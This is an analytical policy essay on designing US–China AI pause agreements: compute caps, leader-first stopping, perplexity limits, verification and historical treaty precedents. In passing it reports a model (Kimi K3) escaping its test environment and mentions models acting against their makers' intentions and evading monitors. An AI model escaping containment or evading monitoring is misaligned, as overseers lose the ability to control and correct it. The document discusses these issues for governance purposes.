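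4. *Monitoring.* An agreement can hold only if the inspection needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the agreement.
5. *Widening the lead.* The leader gets more time if the follower's own research slows or if it learns less from the leader. With these lags, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

The proposition on overtaking is relevant to the American fear of falling behind. In Gan's example, the leader normally spends half of its compute on improving capabilities. It could cut this share to about 0.86% without the follower ever passing it, but the gap would become so small that the leader would have no time to react to a surprise.

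Gan derives what he calls the critical window from the proposition on monitoring. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 for an open race. A country that cheats also gets 1.0 if the other side finds out in time. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

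Inspectors must reach that 32% chance of discovery before the follower catches up. The less time they have, the more inspection the countries must pay for. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspection. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 buys enough inspection to uncover a secret programme after 18 months on average, which gives a 32% chance of discovery after 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up sooner, the agreement would not be worth its cost.

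A secret programme started by the follower on the first day of the pause would need 12 months, which leaves plenty of time. But the follower gains chips every month, so a programme started after one year would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7. The time needed falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the two governments can't sustain the agreement, even though the follower is as far behind as it was at the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

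The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its early progress from the leader, not 81% | 2.5 |
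| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The time to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigned to survival and strategic control, and he also chose how burdensome inspection would be. The payoffs assume milder dangers than the rest of his model. Under the model's own risks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

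The direction of the result is more robust than the date. As long as chips accumulate, a fixed lead protects the leader less each month. This qualifies the claim that a standstill locks in the leader's advantage, because the lead's military value declines even though its size stays the same. It also gives Washington a reason to want a freeze to include chips, or to keep China short of them.

In this model, a closer race makes agreement harder. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's price for inspection, no agreement could begin. Anthropic has argued that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, and Gan's result gives some support for this, for a reason unrelated to bargaining power. Cheaper inspection would also help. At half the price, the countries would need a window of only 3.45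 months, so even these near equals could begin an agreement.

### What each claim has to assume

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have opposed a pause because of China. Their case is strongest if only American companies stop. In the invented example, the follower would then catch up after 9.7 months. With no one left to learn from, it would continue at half its old speed, so a year into the pause it would be only about one month ahead. For China to gain a large lead, the American halt would have to last well over a year, Washington would have to do nothing about it, and Chinese companies would have to be good at leading as well as following.

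Gan's figures are even less alarming for Americans. If the follower cheated from the first day while the leader waited out the planned 36-month pause, the follower would overtake the leader for a time. The leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. Losing the lead temporarily could still be dangerous, for example if China used its better models to attack American networks. Gan's agreement game rests on that possibility.

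Parrack similarly argues that the United States can slow down without giving up its advantage, which lies in computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems take over more research work, a country with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. He considers three objections: China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling could matter a lot, because if five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have less than twice the computing power of a single combined Chinese project.

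The Chinese claim that a pause would lock in the American lead holds only if the pause involves a standstill, a freeze on chips, or both. A standstill would disadvantage China only if it had been catching up. Newer estimates suggest that it has been, with its lag falling from seven months to four or less. If so, a standstill would stop it just short of the frontier.

But past progress may be a poor guide. If Parrack is right that chips will increasingly set the pace of research, the American lead will grow unless something stops it. A pause would then protect China from falling further behind, and Beijing should want one soon, while its models are close and before its shortage of chips matters more. This reasoning, meant to reassure Americans that they can slow down, also gives China a reason to accept a pause.

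Graylin doubts that a few months matter. He sees no finish line in AI and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If he is right, the United States would lose little under a common ceiling, as would China under a standstill, but few people in either government seem to agree with him.

The table applies the numbers of the invented example to the main types of freeze.

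| Type of freeze | Lead in models | Lead in chips | Whose complaint it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill in training only | Stays at 7 months | Stays at 10 to 1, and grows if export controls tighten | China's, if it had been catching up |
| Standstill in training and chips | Stays at 7 months | Fixed at 10 to 1 | China's |
| Common ceiling at the leader's level | Gone after 9.7 months | As for a standstill in training | America's, although China cannot pass |
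| The same ceiling, with all copying blocked | Gone after 14 months | The same | Partly both |
| Cap of 10^26 operations per run | Changes little because of the cap | Ten runs to one | Neither |
| Cap of 10^25 operations per run | Probably shrinks | Ten runs to one | America's |
| Halt by American companies alone | Gone after 9.7 months, then a slow Chinese lead | Stays at 10 to 1 | America's |

If a common ceiling were later lifted, both complaints could prove right in turn. The follower would catch up during the pause, as American critics fear. Once the leader could train freely again, it would advance twice as fast as a follower with nothing left to copy. In the example, it would regain a lead of three and a half months after another 9.7 months, and the gap would keep widening towards the original seven.

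## Limits that bind the leader: levels, order and expiry

The most convincing Chinese objection is to limits that leave the United States ahead, so one answer is to write a limit that binds the United States first. Negotiators can do this by choosing the limit's level, the order in which countries stop, what counts toward the limit and when it ends. Each choice requires the United States to give up something different.

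### How high to set a common ceiling

A common ceiling at the leader's present level answers the complaint about unequal texts. It also answers the complaint about unequal effects, at least for models, because the follower catches up after 9.7 months in the invented example. The leader loses its lead in models but keeps its chips.

A higher ceiling would be easier for the leader to accept. If the ceiling were three months above the leader's level, the leader would reach it in three months with its seven-month lead intact. The follower would catch up 9.7 months later. But both countries would end up with more dangerous models, and the leader would have sole use of the best ones for most of a year.

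Many drafts set the ceiling as a number of training operations, which is easier to measure than capability. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI systems above a single worldwide compute threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe how to enforce such a ban with a "Compute Pause Button". They combine chips that cannot exceed a set number of operations, a registry that tracks each chip from factory to user, and laws such as export controls, production quotas and licences. They think the scheme would fail if any one of these were missing.

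Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it when a model matches earlier results with less computing. A cap of 10^25 operations, a figure they cite from other proposals, would immediately rule out the largest American training runs. If the panel then cut the cap to a third each year, after ten months it would fall to about 4 × 10^24, the estimated computing used to train DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and would begin to restrict Chinese companies as well.

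This order suits China, but the means of enforcement do not. The United States and its allies mostly decide export controls and production quotas, and Beijing already objects to the existing controls. The pause button would therefore need more than an equal numerical limit in its text to avoid the charge of kicking away the ladder.

A compute cap also leaves much research unrestricted. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing behind 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such work much. This weakens a cap as a safety measure but helps a country with good engineers and few chips. The advantage may not last, because the computing needed for the more compute-intensive innovations has doubled every year.

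### Letting the leader stop first

Huang Hua's 1982 nuclear disarmament plan called for the superpowers to make cuts before China did. In an AI version, the leader would stop first, and the follower would continue until the gap shrank to an agreed size, which need not be zero. Both would then hold their positions. In the invented example, the follower would cut the lead from seven months to three in about 4.7 months.

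Having the leader stop first is the best answer to suspicion about its motives, because the leader gives something up before it receives anything. But it also exposes the leader to bad faith: the follower could hide its progress to prolong the leader's halt, or reach the agreed point and find a reason to continue. The leader could protect itself by stopping for a fixed number of months, after which its duty would lapse unless the follower had stopped too. The agreement would have to state the follower's stopping point from the start.

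AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes close to a leader-first plan. The simplest of its four options is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Washington could enforce the pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running finished models. But the group orders its options by how hard they are to carry out, not by how far China has caught up. Amodei's plan also starts with American companies, but it requires that America keep its lead.

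### Counting all research computing

A limit on the size of each training run still favours the side with more chips. A cap on all the computing a country uses to improve its models would remove this advantage.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move computing from capabilities research to other uses. In the paper's sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing for such research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, by about a year.

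A percentage cap would not meet the Chinese objection, though it may be good for safety. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing and the follower 10, and each spends 64% on capabilities research. The last column uses Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing.

| Rule | Leader's research | Follower's research | Leader's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64 units | 6.4 units | 3.2 times |
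| At most 15% each | 15 units | 1.5 units | 3.2 times |
| At most 6.4 units each | 6.4 units | 6.4 units | None |

Under the equal total, the leader gives up nine-tenths of its research computing and the follower gives up nothing. The leader could still use the chips to serve customers, which would soften the loss considerably. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its AI computing into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. The leader could also return the chips to research on the day it left the agreement.

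### The naval ratios of 1922

If the leader refuses equal totals, the parties can negotiate unequal ones, as the great powers did in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed.

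Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they thought they needed to defend home waters. American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions and learned that its delegates could settle for 60%, so the Americans held out for that figure. In return for accepting it, Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which the original American plan would have scrapped. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet would have had to fight there far from a proper base, so the ratio understated Japan's strength in its own waters.

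The United States gave up a building programme that Japan could not have matched. Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the lower figure largely for that reason. Japan's navy already took almost a third of the national budget.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. Their anger grew when the London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved it. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 damaged its relations with the other powers. In 1934 its negotiators demanded a "common upper limit" for all three navies, which the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington treaty ended on December 31, 1936.

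A 5:3 ratio in research computing would be much better for China than the present gap in chips. But it would make China's second place explicit, which is what Japanese naval officers resented about their own ratio even when it benefited Japan. Once the naval limits ended, the United States outbuilt Japan many times over. A trailing country with weaker industry can lose more from the end of an unequal limit than from the limit itself, though its leaders may find this hard to say at home.

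### Dangerous capabilities as the trigger

Negotiators could also tie the limit to a model's dangerous capabilities, wherever its developer is based. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional rule for AI that automates AI research. Experts would specify which activities carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that passed a threshold would get incentives to move resources elsewhere, for instance into new applications. Finke mentions other possible triggers, such as a system that can copy itself or carry out cyberattacks on its own.

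This design comes closest to meeting Yuyuantantian's demand to separate security threats from competition. The leader will usually reach a dangerous capability first and so lose the benefit of being first. But Chinese models could soon meet some triggers too, as Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment suggests.

The limit may treat companies less equally once it is triggered. If a company can continue once it has proved its safeguards, a laboratory with few safety researchers will wait longer than a rich one. Followers would then be held up by a requirement that the leader had already met, unless the leader shared its safety methods. Capability limits also face a technical problem. As Finke acknowledges, nobody has yet defined levels that a determined developer could not evade.

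### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. It shows how well a model predicts text. A program divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the usual formula is

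log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and a recent model at about 0.76.

Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then face a further limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before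 each step up.

This is a common ceiling that rises in stages. In theory it would bind the leader first, because the company whose model was best at prediction would reach the limit while others still had room. That is doubtful in practice, because the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not the later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

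Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made this objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but Anthropic rated GPT-4o's overall capability at 127 and o1's at 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable (137 against 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

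OpenAI's history suggests that the gap in coverage is large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit near GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of the progress made in that time. A leader with ten times the chips could stay ahead under such a limit by using them for reinforcement learning.

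Kaplan thought this shift would also be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training, and he said there was evidence that faulty ones had contributed to recent incidents.

His other objection was that companies could easily worsen their scores without weakening their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however capable the model was. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, or disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

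Even honestly reported scores need adjusting. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so a simple limit per token would stop an Anthropic model before an equally capable OpenAI one. OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment was easy. Countries would have to negotiate it, because the choice of test text also affects the scores. A test mostly in English could make Chinese models look weaker than they are and leave them more room under the limit.

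These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not suggested doing so. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even the simple limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but they note that Pachocki did not name one. Gaming the limit is a bigger problem between rival governments than between companies with the same auditor.

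It is also unclear who must reach the milestone before a limit rises. If each company may continue once its own monitoring is good enough, the richest will probably go first, and the limit will hold the followers back for longer. The limit stays the same for everyone if all companies must wait for a monitoring method that all of them can use.

### When the limit ends

An expiry date answers the charge that a limit permanently preserves the leader's rank. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its aim. Most only contain rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave.

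He considers a compute cap agreed between NATO members and China, with the United States about seven months ahead, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

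Governments expect their views of AI to change quickly, so they will hesitate to join an agreement they can't leave, and may cheat if they feel trapped in one. But if leaving is easy, members can rely less on each other's promises. Finke chose four months for the withdrawal clause because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outside country started building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the clause.

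Equal notice would still favour the side with more chips. In the earlier example, a training run beyond the frozen frontier took the leader 1.2 months and the follower 12. If both waited out a four-month notice period before training, the leader would have its new model about five months after the notice and the follower after sixteen. China would therefore have good reason to ask for longer notice or a limit on chips.

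If a standstill expired, the leader would still be ahead. If a common ceiling expired, the two sides would be level until the leader's chips let it pull away again. In either case, both sides would have new algorithms that the limit had kept them from using, so progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these algorithms before the limit expired, which would help the follower most.

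A common ceiling could therefore reverse the usual preferences about timing. China would have reason to want a long term, since it would need years to make up its shortage of chips, while the leader would want an early end. Under a standstill, a follower that had been catching up would be the one wanting an early end. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position, and either country could fear that outcome.

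A fixed expiry date also has drawbacks for safety. Finke notes that companies could prepare for the day the limit lapsed and lobby governments not to renew it. But requiring every major party's consent for renewal would protect China better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected its members without nuclear weapons. In 1995, a majority of the treaty's parties could bind those members permanently.

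### Why a leader would accept

A leader has little obvious reason to sign an agreement that erases its lead. It can refuse and stay ahead, and if AI soon speeds up its own development, even a few months' lead may be decisive.

Parrack replies that the lead in models is worth less than it seems. China could take much of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, and American companies are not on course to defend themselves against a state. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security. Haste also causes delays, and OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

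He also argues that the United States could rebuild its lead. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast. This is a good argument for American readers, but it will not reassure Chinese ones. It makes a ceiling on models acceptable to the leader because the leader would keep its chips. It therefore does not support an equal limit on research computing, which would do more for China.

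In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. If so, the United States can't get an agreement that preserves its lead, and must choose between one that lets China catch up and none at all. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to encourage a deal by threatening to throttle trade. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also strengthen the Chinese complaint about economic coercion.

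Whether the leader accepts limits depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt both of its naval rivals, but it accepted equality with Britain, partly because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. Private investors are paying for much of the AI race, and they have been less reluctant to spend.

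## What the follower receives, and who writes and inspects the rules

If a limit binds the leader first, the follower loses less by signing. Negotiators can also offer the follower something in return and give it a say in writing and policing the rules. China has previously joined a treaty on such terms, after refusing an earlier version that offered developing countries too little.

### China and the Montreal Protocol

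In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the production and use of CFCs and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer and were found in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Rich countries had done most of the damage. They had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). China had 12 CFC factories by 1989 and India had four, and neither country signed. Indian officials feared "green imperialism", in which their country would depend on foreign companies for the substitutes.

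For *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano (2003) interviewed officials about Beijing's debate over joining the Montreal Protocol. The chemical industry ministry feared that imported substitutes would close newly opened plants, and the State Planning Commission feared slower growth. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because China could not otherwise export refrigerators made with CFCs to the treaty's members. The ministries agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed money and technology. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund in 1989, and the members created one in London in June 1990.

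The main terms are in three clauses: the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* on developing countries, *Article 10* on money and *Article 4* on trade.

- A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay its obligations by ten years.
- Rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals.
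- If the money or technology fails to arrive, a developing country can declare that it is unable to comply. Nobody may then start proceedings against it until the members have met to consider the complaint.
- Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They could exempt a non-member that obeyed the limits anyway.

At the London meeting, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that China's delegate promised to recommend ratification. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, dates China's accession to June 14, 1991. That month the members raised the fund's first budget from $160 million to $200 million, according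 to a written answer in Hansard (1991).

The grace period worked much like Huang Hua's plan for the superpowers to disarm first. Industrialized countries phased out the main halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996, while Chinese production kept growing. By 1997 China made 34% of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, but it counted as a developing country because the test was consumption per person. Its first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs, took effect in 1999.

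Rich countries mostly kept their promise to pay. The Multilateral Fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. But Zhao and Ortolano report a shortfall of nearly $10 million in December 1994, and some experts suspected that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had joined. The fund had a record budget of $965 million for 2024–26. A technical panel estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat calls adequate. Only $360 million of that was new money.

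### What depended on cheap substitutes

Almost any treaty could include the grace period and the conditional duties, but the money is harder to copy. A refrigerator factory that gave up CFCs bought another chemical and new equipment and went on making refrigerators, so the fund could calculate the extra cost and pay it. A country that gives up a frontier model can't buy a safe equivalent. It loses the income and discoveries the model would have produced, which nobody can reliably estimate.

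China's conduct shows how much the substitutes mattered. A 1992 amendment to the Protocol added controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide. China had no substitute that it trusted to work in its own soils and climate, and the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly resisted. Ratification would have brought more money for testing alternatives, but China had still not ratified that amendment or any later one when Zhao and Ortolano completed their study. Pfluger concludes that the Protocol is a poor model for problems that lack clear and affordable payments backed by a threat to restrict trade.

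The sums involved in AI are also much larger. The fund's grants over more than thirty years total about 7% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single round in 2026. Washington would be very unlikely to pay its main rival on the scale needed, and even in 1990 one major donor insisted that the fund should not set a precedent.

China could keep its refrigerator exports by joining the Montreal Protocol. Another reason a similar trade threat would work poorly for AI is that the United States already withholds its best chips from China and has offered no treaty that would restore access. Threatening to withhold them has little force left, so offering to supply them would probably achieve more.

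### Four things a leader could offer

Older models are the easiest to give. An American security official would object that Chinese companies could distil them or that the Chinese army could use them. The leader could offer access over the internet instead of copies, so that it could watch for misuse and cut off offenders. But the order of June 12, 2026 showed how quickly Washington can end such access. China would also gain little, since its companies trail by roughly four to seven months and a year-old American model would probably be worse than their own. Countries with no frontier laboratories would gain more.

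Shared safety research is the closest AI has to a substitute for CFCs, because it could make a model of a given capability less dangerous. It would also help laboratories with few safety researchers meet the conditions of a capability limit. In Gan's model, a pause can also last longer if both countries do the same safety research. The objection is that methods for making models obey also make them more useful, and that an adversary could use details of a monitoring system to evade it. Governments could therefore begin by sharing test methods and reports of failures, while keeping the workings of their monitors secret. The leader would give up little in this exchange, which is also the most likely to pass a security review.

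A guarantee of peaceful use would copy Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that the follower could always get chips and models for its hospitals, factories and universities. But the same chips can train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a partial answer in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to enter the building to check the wiring, but they would not need to read any code. The military objection still stands, because a hacking unit could run models on these chips just as a hospital could.

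China would value relief from chip controls most. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that if outsiders could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, Washington could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies would sell more. But the United States could not take back chips once they were delivered, so if the agreement collapsed, China would have the hardware and be free to train with it. Delivering the chips in instalments would limit how many China had by then, and China could resume training if the deliveries stopped.

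The exporter could also sell chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Beijing, which already fears tampering, would see this as an off switch under foreign control. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which might reassure China if it were one of them.

### Whether the nuclear promises were kept

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members without nuclear weapons access to civilian technology and eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers. The first promise was partly kept, since Japan and South Korea built large nuclear power industries without having the bomb. But the treaty does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular reactor, and from the 1970s the main suppliers agreed on stricter conditions among themselves. In 2008 they exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from one of the most important conditions,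 giving it access to trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to obtain.

The record on disarmament is worse than the 85% cut in the superpowers' stockpiles since 1980 suggests. The cuts came through separate agreements and national decisions, and the last agreed limits have lapsed. In a non-binding opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice said that governments must conclude disarmament negotiations, not merely hold them. In 2016 the court dismissed a case the Marshall Islands had brought against Britain over the same duty, without ruling on whether Britain had breached that duty.

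An enforceable promise would need amounts and dates, someone to judge whether the leader had met them, and a consequence the follower could trigger itself. The Montreal Protocol has all of these to some degree. A treaty on AI could copy it by suspending the follower's cap if promised chips did not arrive. But this would be riskier than suspending a limit on CFCs, which allows some extra tonnes of gas, because the follower could train the very model the treaty was meant to prevent. It would be safer for the leader to deposit the chips or money with a third country before the follower's duties began.

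### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that each side's declared use of chips follows the rules and checking that it has no undeclared use. Scher and Thiergart would start by locating the chips. Each government would declare its data centres and the chips inside them, and inspectors would count a random sample and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

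Inspectors next have to account for the chips' time. A training run of 10^25 operations takes very roughly 7 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre with 10,000 of them provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of that time, 360,000 hours remain unexplained, and a cheat would need about 19 months to hide the run there. With twenty such centres, the cheat could hide it in one month.

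Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of distributed training. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

Inspectors could check what the chips were doing by repeating part of the declared work in a computing centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two on outside devices that record network traffic or power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, though nobody knows how many violations they would catch. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state.

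Until then inspectors would need more intrusive access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous checks inside declared sites and notes that the IAEA already uses round-the-clock surveillance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less invasive method, which locates a chip by how quickly it responds to trusted servers, and proposes using export controls as a trial for later agreements. This makes technical sense but would be diplomatically awkward, because Beijing would first encounter the system as a means of enforcing controls against China.

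### A scenario in which China inspects the United States

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the leader faces most of the inspections. An American company, working with its government, builds a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. They assume that the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to reach superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. China has few chips, so it faces few inspections, and it may also receive the previous generation of models or a share of America's economic gains.

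Scher and Thiergart present this as one of three plausible stories, not as a forecast. In it the follower inspects and the leader slows down, the reverse of what the ladder-kicking charge describes. But China gets these terms by threatening war, and Washington would still want to know what China was doing with its own chips. They also say that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the offer of equal treatment depends on the controls failing.

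### Whether equal inspection is fair

The side with more chips will receive more visits under any common rule, but it can also hide more. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing and the follower has 10, and inspectors can account for 95% of each. The leader then has 5 unexplained units, half as much as the follower's entire stock, while the follower has half a unit. Equal accuracy therefore gives the follower much weaker assurance. A fairer rule would allow each side the same unexplained amount. If that amount were half a unit, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the leader's chips. The IAEA already sets its goal for plutonium as an absolute amount, aiming to detect the diversion of about 8 kilograms whether a country has a little or a lot.

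Both the follower and the leader may fear that inspectors will spy. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to inspectors obstructed arms control until the early 1970s, when the superpowers settled for satellites and other remote monitoring. With AI, the leader is nervous too, because an inspector in an American laboratory might learn how to build the world's best model. Belfield lists Western fears of Chinese spying among the reasons an international agency might exclude China.

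An honest Chinese declaration would have to include any chips imported in breach of American export controls, which would show Washington which loopholes to close. It would also give a rival the locations of China's most valuable data centres. China could reasonably ask for an amnesty on past purchases and a ban on using declarations to enforce export controls. Without those protections, even an inspection rule worded identically for both sides would help the United States maintain its embargo.

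Whistleblowers raise the opposite problem, because Washington would learn less from them than Beijing would. Employees of American AI companies could sign a public letter about pacing, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would probably take a much greater risk. Sealed monitoring devices could reduce the imbalance, but only if engineers from both countries had examined the design and neither country had built the devices alone.

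### Who drafts and who votes

Members of the Montreal Protocol decide on funding by consensus if they can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. The fund's first executive committee had seven members from each group. The members have rarely needed the voting rule. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an impending vote on a committee seat in July 2026 would have been their first failure to reach consensus in 40 years.

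A similar rule for AI would stop an American-led majority from imposing a lower cap on China. But it would also let either side block a lower cap when better algorithms made the old one useless. Negotiators could reduce that danger by writing the reductions into the treaty in advance and requiring both sides to agree before anyone relaxed them.

Whoever writes the first text chooses what to measure. If the United States and China wrote it together, China could no longer say that others had designed the rules, but the rest of the world could. Drafting in a UN forum would answer that complaint, but the talks could deadlock, as they have in the Conference on Disarmament, which has been unable to negotiate on fissile material. Alternatively, the two governments could write the numbers into a first draft and then let other countries amend it, as Mexico and others did with the Non-Proliferation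 Treaty. China would then have to accept the joint drafting role that it condemned when the United States and the Soviet Union held it.

Equal duties for companies are easier to write. The same inspectors would visit OpenAI and Moonshot, and the treaty would drop exemptions like the one for American-owned data centres in the November chip rule. Military and intelligence sites are harder. If both governments exempt them, each can move forbidden work there, and if neither does, inspectors will have to enter some of the most secret buildings in both countries.

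### Which design answers which charge

| Design | Unequal text | Unequal effects | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling at the leader's level | Yes | For models | The gap in chips |
| Leader stops first | Favours the follower | Partly | The follower may delay its own stop |
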